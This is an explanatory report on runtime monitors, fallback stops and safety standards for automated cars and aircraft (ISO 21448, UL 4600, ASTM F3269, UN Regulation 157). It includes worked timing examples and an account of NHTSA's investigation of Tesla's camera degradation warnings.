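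Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, examined what a remote operator must do after a car stops itself. The operator must work out what happened inside and around the car, make sure the cause is gone, choose or approve a way back into traffic, and sometimes drive the car. All this may follow hours of monotony, and the operator may be watching several vehicles. Kröger and Brettin think mistakes are likely at first. They reached this conclusion by working through possible scenarios, not by observing operators.

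Remote operators usually depend on data from the car, so fog that blocks the camera's view also blocks the operator's. A long break in the radio connection, one of nearly 30 reasons Kröger and Brettin list for a car to stop itself, prevents anyone from helping remotely.

### Whether stopping is safe

When an automated car cannot continue, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition, which usually means standing still with its hazard lights on. Kröger and Brettin stress that this is only the state with the least risk in the circumstances, and may still not be safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) adds that a car that stops without analysing its surroundings has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre. After a perception failure, the car may be unable to do this analysis.

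The recovery set of the taxiing aircraft has the same limitation. The only safety limit in that simulation was the edge of the runway, which a stopped aircraft never crosses. Stopping there would be dangerous if another aircraft were about to land. A proof that stopping is safe covers only the hazards included in the safety limits, and moving traffic is hard to include because its drivers may or may not react in time.

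Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, collected public reports of automated vehicles whose stops caused trouble:

- In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the North Beach district of San Francisco and blocked its narrow streets.
- During severe weather in Austin, several vehicles pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked traffic, including a ramp.
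- In 2026, also in Austin, a vehicle stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and got in the way of an ambulance crew.

The reports don't show how often such stops happen or how many crashes other stops prevented. Only the second case clearly involved a fallback for bad conditions. The first shows that one cause can stop many vehicles at once, which an analysis of a single car would miss. A fog bank could do the same to a fleet whose cars all use the same camera network.

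A car that is stationary on a motorway endangers the people inside it. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in October 2025 that came to public attention the following year. Just before 9.30 pm on 6 October, a Tesla Model 3 was standing in the centre lane of a Florida motorway when a lorry struck it and pushed it into another. Shortly after 3 am on 31 October, a pickup truck ran into the back of a Model 3 that had stopped on a motorway in Arizona. Both Tesla drivers died.

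Tesla confirmed in its reports to the US regulator that a driver assistance system was engaged in both cars. The company blacked out the description of each crash and the software version as confidential, so the public does not know whether the software, the driver or something else caused the cars to stop. The crashes are therefore not evidence that a fallback failed, but they do show the danger of standing still in a fast lane at night. A driver approaching at 30 m/s who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 m to stop.

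The risk also depends on how often a car stops and for how long. Kröger and Brettin cite a proposal to judge a minimal risk condition jointly by the frequency of the manoeuvres, the danger of the position and the rate at which the stops are resolved. Under European Union rules, a fully automated car may leave the condition only after a self-check or an operator has confirmed that the cause is gone. If a monitor raises one false alarm per hour of driving and each stop lasts 10 minutes, the car is stopped for a seventh of the time.

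On a motorway, a better recovery set would contain only states in which the car has stopped on the hard shoulder. Reaching the shoulder by dead reckoning is difficult. A car 1.8 m wide on a 3 m shoulder has 0.6 m to spare on each side. With the sensors in the earlier example, the uncertainty in its position would be 1.2 m after the 4 seconds that the move might take. If the initial heading error were 0.1 degrees and the gyroscope drifted by 0.02 degrees per second, the uncertainty would be 0.4 m and the car would fit.

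Other traffic is harder to account for than the car's own position. In those 4 seconds, another vehicle approaching from behind 5 m/s faster gains 20 m, so a gap that was clear in the last good image may have closed. The car needs a rear-facing radar or another sensor that the failure did not affect. Without one, it would have to keep a wide gap beside it whenever it drives, as the drone kept a landing site within reach, and dense traffic may not leave one.

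## What the safety standards require in the field

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. A perception contract would appear in it as a claim, for example that the taxiing aircraft's position error stays within 1.3 m. After a fallback controller stops a vehicle safely, the manufacturer still has to find out why perception failed. The failure may be one of the rare ones the safety case allowed for, or it may show that the safety case is wrong.

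### Monitoring over seconds and over months

Engineers use the word "monitoring" for two activities. A runtime monitor inside the vehicle checks the current input and can trigger the brakes within seconds. Fleet monitoring gathers data from many vehicles over weeks or months, which the manufacturer uses to test the claims in the safety case.

A runtime monitor has no access to the true state, so it can't count the violations it misses. Engineers can often work out the true state afterwards from recordings, for example using corrected satellite positions, and then count the misses. This comes too late for the vehicle that made the recording, but the engineers can still change the software or restrict where the rest of the fleet may drive.

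Hodge and colleagues argue that an autonomous system must keep checking during operation that it meets its safety requirements, and log any violation that would invalidate the safety case. The developer also needs a plan for responding to alerts, which covers what to do immediately, how to assess the impact and how to repair the fault.

According to *The Operation Phase as the Currently Underestimated Phase* (2023), European Union rules and a German regulation on highly automated driving already require continuous monitoring of some vehicles in the field. In the United States, the regulator can open a defect investigation, as it did over Tesla's camera degradation warnings.

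### ISO 21448 and hazards without a fault

A car's camera can work exactly as designed and still give the controller a dangerous estimate in fog. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, covers faults such as a broken wire or a failed processor. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, and attributes them to insufficient specification or insufficient performance (ISO, 2022). A specification is insufficient if, for example, nobody decided what the car should do when spray hides the lane markings. Most violations of a perception contract arise from insufficient performance, such as a network that can't measure distances accurately through spray.

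The standard applies to systems ranging from simple driver assistance to full automation and especially to emergency functions such as automatic braking. It also covers foreseeable misuse and remote operators whose decisions could create a hazard. It excludes cyberattacks. It applies only to road vehicles, so it does not cover the taxiing aircraft.

The first edition, from June 2022, is still current in late 2026. ISO (2026) is working on a replacement, which reached the working-draft stage in July.

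ISO 21448 gives guidance on design, testing, and how manufacturers should keep the system safe during operation. It sets no maximum detection delay or false alarm rate. Developers must choose and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. False alarms still matter under the standard, because a car that brakes hard for an object that isn't there creates a hazard even when the system has no fault.

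### UL 4600 and safety performance indicators

UL 4600, published by the American safety organisation UL, requires a safety case for vehicles that operate without human supervision. The current edition is the third, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). It does not cover whether a human driver can take over in time.

A safety case can become wrong after approval, for example because the traffic changes or a software update has side effects. UL 4600 therefore requires safety performance indicators. An indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, and the developer links it to a claim in the safety case. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is false. A claim can also be false when its indicator has not crossed the threshold, as *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) points out.

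Lagging indicators count events that caused harm or nearly did, such as crashes. Leading indicators are meant to warn earlier, for example by counting how often a fallback activates unexpectedly. UL 4600 does not accept a safety case that relies on lagging indicators alone. It also recommends checking whether the leading indicators predicted the events that the lagging ones later recorded, and adjusting the leading indicators if they did not.

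When an indicator crosses its threshold, the developer has to find the cause and respond. Ratiu and colleagues list possible responses, from reducing speeds and shrinking the operating area to grounding the whole fleet. Engineers may also have to update the software, the training data or the safety case.

How quickly a defect must be repaired depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose a defect causes one crash per 100,000 hours of driving, and each car drives for one hour a day. If the repair takes 30 days, the expected number of crashes in that time is 0.03 for a fleet of 100 cars and three for a fleet of 10,000.

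UL 4600 requires developers to measure perception errors but doesn't set a limit on them. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which examined the draft that went to a vote, found that developers had to report at least the rates of missed objects and false detections. UL states that the standard contains no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable levels of risk. The limits on detection delay and false alarms are therefore up to the developer.

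Ratiu and colleagues, most of whom worked for companies in the Volkswagen group, also looked for ways the indicators could fail. A large safety case has too many claims for each to have an indicator. A leading indicator may give its warning too late for engineers to respond, or their response may not be enough to prevent a loss.

Their remedy is to monitor the indicators themselves. If a crash happens and no indicator for a lower-level claim had crossed its threshold, the set of indicators was inadequate. That check works only after a crash, but another of theirs can work earlier because it looks for a high-level claim that fails while all the indicators below it look normal.

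### ASTM F3269 and runtime assurance for aircraft

UL 4600 mainly covers the safety argument, while ASTM F3269 describes the equipment on board. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), replaced a 2017 edition that Cofer's taxiing test had followed. ASTM wrote it mainly for unmanned aircraft, but it can also apply to aircraft with a pilot.

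ASTM's design is a Simplex architecture with an added input manager, which checks data before they reach the monitor and the fallback controller, which ASTM calls a recovery function. The monitor, the switch, the recovery function and the input manager must all be "assured", meaning that there is enough evidence that engineers developed them rigorously. The component they guard, such as a camera network, does not have to be assured.

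In one of the standard's examples, the unassured component is the pilot rather than a neural network. The example is a system on some F-16 fighters that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the flight path is clear.

#### Which data the fallback may trust

ASTM F3269 allows the recovery function to use only assured data from the input manager, not raw estimates from an unassured network. The input manager must check that unassured values are within a valid range and that all data are consistent with known models of behaviour. It must also report the accuracy and delay of the data it passes on.

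These checks may not catch a perception error. A compass reading of 400 degrees fails a range check, but a camera estimate of 2 m from the centre line passes even if the true distance is 4 m. If the error is steady, the estimate will probably also be consistent with the aircraft's motion. The standard permits comparisons between redundant sensors, which could reveal the error, but the designer has to decide which comparisons are needed.

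#### Where the protection applies

ASTM F3269 requires the designer to calculate the conditions under which the protection works. If D_M is the set of conditions in which a monitor can detect misbehaviour and D_RF is the set in which a recovery function can keep the system safe, the coverage is their intersection:

D_RTA = D_M ∩ D_RF

Suppose engineers have shown that the taxiing aircraft's monitor works in clear weather and rain, and that its brakes work in clear weather and snow. Together, they cover only clear weather. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, members of the group that revised the standard, explain that a designer must either add monitors and recovery functions for the uncovered conditions or prohibit operation in them. The aircraft also needs a way to recognise that it has left the covered conditions.

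#### Delay and false alarms

The designer must quantify every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. The standard sets no maximum delay, but it requires the recovery function to keep the system within its safety bounds, which implies a limit for each aircraft.

In the earlier example, a perception error turns an aircraft towards the runway edge at 5 m/s. With straight-line braking at 2 m/s², the aircraft stays on the runway only if detection takes no more than about 2.3 seconds. The average delay of 2.1 seconds meets this limit, but the longest delays do not, so a designer who documented only the average would have missed the problem.

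The rule on false alarms is weaker. The designer "should" choose a threshold with an acceptable false alarm rate and include that rate in the specification for the larger system. ASTM uses "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements. Late alarms are usually more dangerous than false ones, which may justify the weaker rule, but an aircraft that stops unnecessarily on a busy runway is also in danger.

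The monitor must also be able to return control to the main system. Taken literally, this requirement rules out the taxiing design by Sinha and colleagues, which never switches back during a run. Returning control is simple for the F-16 because the system can calculate whether the flight path is clear of the ground, but it is much harder to confirm that a camera has recovered.

### One error bound on three timescales

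An operator could apply both kinds of monitoring to the taxiing aircraft's 1.3 m bound. Suppose the safety case claims that the runtime monitor misses at most 5% of violations.

The check on board is the image score from the taxiing experiment, with its threshold calibrated on recorded violations.

For the fleet indicator, engineers correct the recorded satellite positions after each day's operation and calculate where every aircraft really was. They pick out the runs in which the position error exceeded 1.3 m and check whether the alarm came in time. The indicator is the number of misses in the latest 100 such runs. If the claim is true, the indicator should average about five.

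The operator also has to decide how many misses trigger a revision of the safety case. The table shows how likely a group of 100 violations is to reach each of two possible triggers, assuming misses are independent.

| True miss rate | 8 or more misses | 10 or more misses |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 3% |
| 10% | 79% | 55% |
| 20% | over 99% | over 99% |

The fleet indicator has the same trade-off as the runtime monitor. The operator will revise a correct safety case more often with a trigger of eight than with a trigger of ten, but at ten the operator has only about an even chance of noticing that the miss rate has doubled.

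Detecting a problem in the field is also slow. If 50 aircraft each taxi six times a day and one run in 300 contains a violation, the fleet takes 100 days to collect 100 violations. Counting unexpected stops could serve as a leading indicator and might reveal a problem within a week, but it wouldn't show whether the monitor was missing violations.

If the count reaches the trigger, the operator could first limit camera taxiing to weather in which the monitor still performs well. Engineers would then look for the cause, recalibrate the threshold with the new recordings and revise the claim before lifting the restriction. If an aircraft leaves the runway while the count is still low, the engineers also have to revise the indicator.

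### Binding rules for cars and guidance for aircraft

ISO 21448 and UL 4600 are voluntary, but countries that apply a United Nations vehicle regulation use it to decide which vehicles to approve. Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, has 57 parties (United Nations, 2020). It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and controls its speed on motorway-like roads without continuous driver input.

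The first version of *UN Regulation No. 157* limited the speed to 60 km/h. The amended text (2023) allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre.

The regulation requires a form of runtime monitoring in which the system checks continuously for failures and confirms that its sensors still perform as they should. For example, it might confirm after each start that it has detected at least one object at the full range declared by the manufacturer. This tests how far the sensors can detect objects but not how accurately they measure distance, so it would not by itself show that a perception contract holds.

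#### The ten-second takeover period

The system must immediately ask the driver to take over when it detects a failure that prevents it from meeting the regulation, or an unexpected event such as bad weather or missing lane markings. The request must become more urgent within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the first request. It normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s².

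| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Braking distance at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

The system has to keep driving during those 10 seconds. It is allowed to slow down but normally not to stop. In the earlier dead-reckoning example, a car at 72 km/h without its camera could leave its lane in less than 3 seconds. A car that meets the regulation therefore needs other sensors that can keep it in its lane until the driver takes over.

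The car may begin the manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure, which the regulation defines as a very unlikely failure of an essential part, such as the electronic control unit. The loss of one sensor does not count by itself. Fog does not count either, because the regulation lists bad weather among the ordinary reasons for a takeover request. If a collision is imminent, the car must still brake hard or steer away.

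The 10 seconds start with the takeover request, which follows detection. The takeover rules don't limit how long the system may take to detect a violation or how often it may issue unnecessary takeover requests. A system that takes 5 seconds to detect fog could meet these rules, as could one that takes half a second, although both must still avoid foreseeable and preventable collisions.

#### A wider regulation in draft

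A broader draft regulation, provisionally numbered 185, would cover automated driving systems in general. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on 30 July. It counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object, so it cannot be in force before the end of January 2027.

Manufacturers would need an audited safety management system and would have to monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road (UN News, 2026). According to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the draft relies more on these duties and on the safety case than on fixed pass/fail tests.

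#### Machine learning in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has so far addressed monitoring of machine learning through guidance. Dario and colleagues report that EASA applies the idea of an operational design domain to each machine-learning component, not only to the whole vehicle. The taxiing aircraft's camera network would therefore need its own stated limits, for example on the time of day. EASA also recommends that the training data represent the conditions within those limits. Like other authorities, it stresses the need for out-of-distribution monitoring.

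Adding such a monitor does not guarantee better protection. In the landing experiment by Dario and colleagues, the simple monitor did little better than rejecting images at random. Evidence that a monitor detects errors therefore matters more than its presence.

### Vague standards or necessary freedom

Some critics think the standards are not specific enough for autonomous systems. Hodge and colleagues quote the criticism that existing standards and safety practices do not adequately address the challenges of autonomy. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) calls ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient for cars that drive themselves without constant supervision, and recommends adding UL 4600 and the newer ISO 5083. UL describes its own requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case.

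The missing figures also make compliance harder to judge. ASTM says its mandatory requirements contain enough detail, such as threshold values, to define compliance, but its timing requirement has no threshold value. Two assessors could therefore disagree about whether a designer had addressed the delays adequately, especially if the analysis covered average delays and ignored the longest ones.

Defenders reply that the right figure depends on the system. "We're not standardizing the product," Phil Koopman of Edge Case Research, the company that developed UL 4600 with UL, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. UL 4600 sets requirements for the argument that a vehicle is safe but lets developers choose the technology. Nagarajan and colleagues report that the group behind ASTM F3269 also wanted requirements that would allow different designs,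 and left some guidance on choosing between recovery functions out of the requirements because it was too prescriptive.

The examples in this field support the defenders on the numbers. The taxiing aircraft has 2.3 seconds for detection, but a car travelling at 20 m/s with 60 m of clear road and braking at 5 m/s² has only 1 second for both detection and the brakes' response. A common limit of 2.3 seconds would be dangerous for the car, while a limit of 1 second would cause unnecessary false alarms on the aircraft.

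A standard could let the developer choose the figure and still require evidence for it. The evidence could include the delay that a stated share of cases do not exceed, the false alarm rate per hour, and the conditions in which engineers measured both. A single figure without that information would be easy to check but would be weak evidence of safety. Spotorno and colleagues warn that a threshold fitted to recorded data is not a certified guarantee about false alarms.

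GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*, a summary of the United Nations drafting group's plans for 2026 and beyond, lists in-service monitoring and safety case requirements among the provisions in the group's rules that need amendment or improvement.

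## The investigation of Tesla's camera degradation warnings

Safety standards let developers set their own limits on detection delay and false alarms, and developers don't have to publish them. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has produced one of the more detailed public records of a monitor in everyday use. Since October 2024, it has been investigating whether Tesla's cars warn drivers in time when glare, fog or dust blinds the cameras.

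### A monitor that hands over to the driver

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. In mid-2021, Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla developed a degradation detection system when it made this change, and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

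Tesla's warning system is a runtime monitor, but no perception contract appears in NHTSA's documents. The system checks for conditions that degrade the cameras' view, rather than for perception errors that exceed a stated bound. A miss is therefore a period of degraded vision without a timely alert. The fallback is a human takeover, so the delay in switching to it includes the driver's reaction time.

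Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a post in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave a reason for switching off the radar. Musk wrote that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR", the signal-to-noise ratio. His argument is about driving, where a car that steers by two sensors has to resolve any disagreement between them, and a noisy radar can make its estimate worse. A monitor needs only the disagreement to raise an alarm, so a radar with no influence on the steering could still reveal that the cameras had lost the car ahead. With cameras alone, glare that degrades perception can also degrade the evidence available to the monitor.

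### Nine crashes

The investigation began with four crashes that Tesla had reported under a 2021 standing order, which requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. NHTSA defined the alleged defect in its first letter to the company, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), as a failure of FSD to detect or respond properly to reduced visibility. By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. It had also narrowed the alleged defect to the monitor, which it suspected of failing to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

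In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. In the additional crashes that the agency found in Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA does not say how many of the nine crashes had no alert and how many had a late one. The difference matters because a missing alert may mean that the monitor's score barely responds to glare, while a late one may only mean that the threshold is too high.

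On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million cars, up from 2.4 million. The new figure counts cars equipped with FSD, not cars in which the monitor has failed. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* explains that such an analysis includes technical tests and comparisons with other manufacturers. It usually takes up to 18 months, after which the agency closes the case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA is also examining six more incidents that may be related.

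Tesla has changed the monitor since the first of these crashes. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024. The next day, the company began developing an update to the degradation detection system. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Tesla's analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. This is a weak claim even for those three, because an earlier alert could affect a crash without preventing it. Nine cases are also too few to estimate how much the update helps in general. If they were a random sample of such crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the share the update might affect would be 7% to 70%.

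### The delay in separate pieces

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter with 24 numbered requests. One request divides the time before a handover into intervals for each visibility condition and severity level.

| Interval that NHTSA requests | Place in the time budget |
|---|---|
| From the first view of the fog, dust or glare to the system's recognition of it | Detection delay |
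| From recognition to the decision to keep driving or disengage | Decision |
| From detection to the driver's alert | Decision, when the driver is the fallback |
| From the alert to disengagement | Time for the driver to take over while FSD is still active |

The second and third intervals both start when the system detects the problem, so adding all four would count some time twice. The time budget for the driver has to cover recognition, the alert, the driver's reaction and the braking.

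Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s when glare hides a stopped vehicle 150 m ahead. Braking at 6 m/s² takes 52 m, so the driver has to start braking within 3.9 seconds. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs the alert within 2.4 seconds of the start of the glare, and a distracted driver who takes 3 seconds needs it within 0.9 seconds. If the alert comes one second before impact, neither driver can start braking before the collision.

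The fourth interval creates a separate risk. If FSD disengages 1 second after the alert and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond, nobody controls the car for half a second. For this reason, NHTSA also asks whether the car slows, brakes or steers at or before disengagement.

The first interval can begin before a perception contract is violated, since a camera may see a fog bank 200 m ahead while its estimates of the nearby road are still accurate. But low sun can blind the camera in the first frame where it appears, and the interval then equals the detection delay.

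The letter also covers conditions that the monitor cannot recognise at all, for which no interval exists. For each crash, NHTSA asks for the time between the last visibility alert and the impact, and the number of alerts of each type. One type is "non-driver facing", an internal alert that the driver never sees. These records could show whether the monitor failed to detect the glare or detected it without alerting the driver.

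### Colour, chime and threshold

In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene.

A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying without changing how often they occur, but a driver looking away from the screen may not notice it. In the example of the stopped vehicle, adding a second to the driver's reaction time would use over 40% of the 2.4 seconds available for detection and alert. A measurement of the monitor's delay would not include this extra second.

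NHTSA's questions about two of the updates, which Tesla calls Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, suggest that the monitor is a trained classifier with a threshold, much like the failure predictors used in robotics. The agency requests the threshold, the sizes of the training, validation and test sets, and the number of examples with fog, glare or dust. It also requests counts of true and false positives and negatives, which would give the miss rate and false alarm rate on Tesla's test data.

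Another request covers every update since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections in poor visibility, or the unnecessary braking and slowing they cause. For each one, Tesla has to describe the technical change, such as a new threshold or better labels, and any effect on the rate of missed detections. The answer would show whether Tesla accepted more missed detections in exchange for fewer false ones or improved the classifier.

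### Tesla's public position and its confidential answers

Tesla maintains that cameras are sufficient. In April 2025, it announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates degradation from glare. NHTSA notes this claim in the document that closed the preliminary stage of the case, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). If the claim is correct, the cars would need fewer alerts in glare, but the capability would not help in fog thick enough to hide the road. The July letter requests the results of tests in reduced visibility and a list of the cars and software versions that have the capability.

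The letter also lists 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. In one, Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post about its difficulties with fog, rain and direct sunlight. In another, Tesla wrote that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions. A driver who believes such statements has less reason to watch for fog, and so is a less reliable fallback. NHTSA says that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

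Tesla gave NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it particularly relevant to changes in the monitor and to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras alone, and has demanded the related messages and test records. The contents are not public, so although the title suggests an argument for radar, the document is not evidence that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

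Most of Tesla's technical answers are confidential too. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first response secret "in perpetuity", because competitors could use them to improve their own vehicles and hostile parties could use them to smear the brand. Tesla's 2025 follow-up response has no public version, as NHTSA recorded in its *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

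Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those for the crash-by-crash alert times and the changes to reduce false detections. The deadline for the general intervals stayed the same. As of early December 2026, the answers do not appear to be public, and the case appears to still be open, with no recall. September 2027 would be eighteen months from the upgrade.

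A court ruling has also limited what outsiders can learn. Mealey's (2026) reports in *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* that the Washington Post had sued for access to crash data. The judge found that Tesla's crash narratives and its hardware and software versions were confidential, but that NHTSA had not shown what harm would come from releasing data on the operational design domain. Without the software version, an outside researcher cannot tell whether a crashed car had the updated monitor, and so cannot test whether the update works.

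### What nine crashes can show

The crashes show that the monitor can fail to warn in time in ordinary conditions such as sun glare, and that a supervising driver does not always make up for it. They don't show how often the monitor fails.

If one in 1,000 missed periods of degraded vision ends in a crash, nine crashes would imply about 9,000 misses. The monitor would have missed 1% of all periods of degraded vision if Tesla's cars had encountered 900,000 in total, or half if they had encountered 18,000. The letter requests monthly mileage in each driving mode, from which NHTSA could calculate crashes per mile, but not how often the cameras were impaired.

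Late alerts are also to be expected in crash reports, because a driver who gets a timely alert will usually avoid the crash, and the episode then never enters the reports. Late and missing alerts would therefore dominate the crash record of even an excellent monitor.

Some crashes are probably missing from the record. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. The monitor's most serious failures could be the hardest to find, because a search for crashes with a visibility alert would overlook those in which the monitor detected nothing. The 2026 letter reduces this problem by explicitly including crashes in which only a later assessment identified poor visibility. However, it requires FSD to have been active within 15 seconds of the crash, compared with 30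 seconds in the 2024 letter, so it excludes a crash 20 seconds after a handover.

Crash reports can also arrive late. In August 2025, NHTSA opened a separate audit, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), because Tesla had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. Late reports may therefore raise a count of recent crashes even if crashes have not become more frequent. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes further deaths in federal records, but redactions limit what the public can learn about them, and their number alone is not evidence about the visibility monitor.

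False alarms seldom cause a crash, so crash reports rarely capture them. By May 2022, NHTSA (2022) had received 758 reports of unexpected braking in recent Model 3 and Model Y cars and had opened a separate investigation. Those reports concern braking, not visibility alerts, so they cannot provide a false alarm rate for the degradation monitor. A driver who complains about sudden braking on a clear road may never report an unnecessary yellow message.

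Measuring the miss rate would require a sample of drives chosen without regard to how they ended. Reviewers or an independent sensor would have to mark when the cameras were impaired, and engineers could then count how often an alert came in time. Tesla's test data might work if the company selected them this way, but images picked for their difficulty would not represent ordinary driving.

### A power cut in San Francisco

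Public information about another operator, Waymo, concerns the fallback more than the monitor. During a power cut, Waymo's driverless cars ask remote staff to confirm that a junction is safe to cross. In a San Francisco blackout on 20 December 2025, the cars sent more requests than the staff could handle, and cars stopped in traffic lanes and junctions while they waited. This account comes from a competitor, Tesla (2026), which cited Waymo's own statements in a regulatory filing.

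Both companies rely on people to back up their software, but those people fail in different ways. Each Tesla driver supervises one car and may not notice the alert. Waymo's staff received the requests for help but could not answer them all quickly, because one cause had affected many cars at once. A fleet operator therefore has to plan for the largest number of simultaneous requests as well as the average. The filing does not show how often Waymo's cars sent unnecessary requests or failed to send necessary ones.
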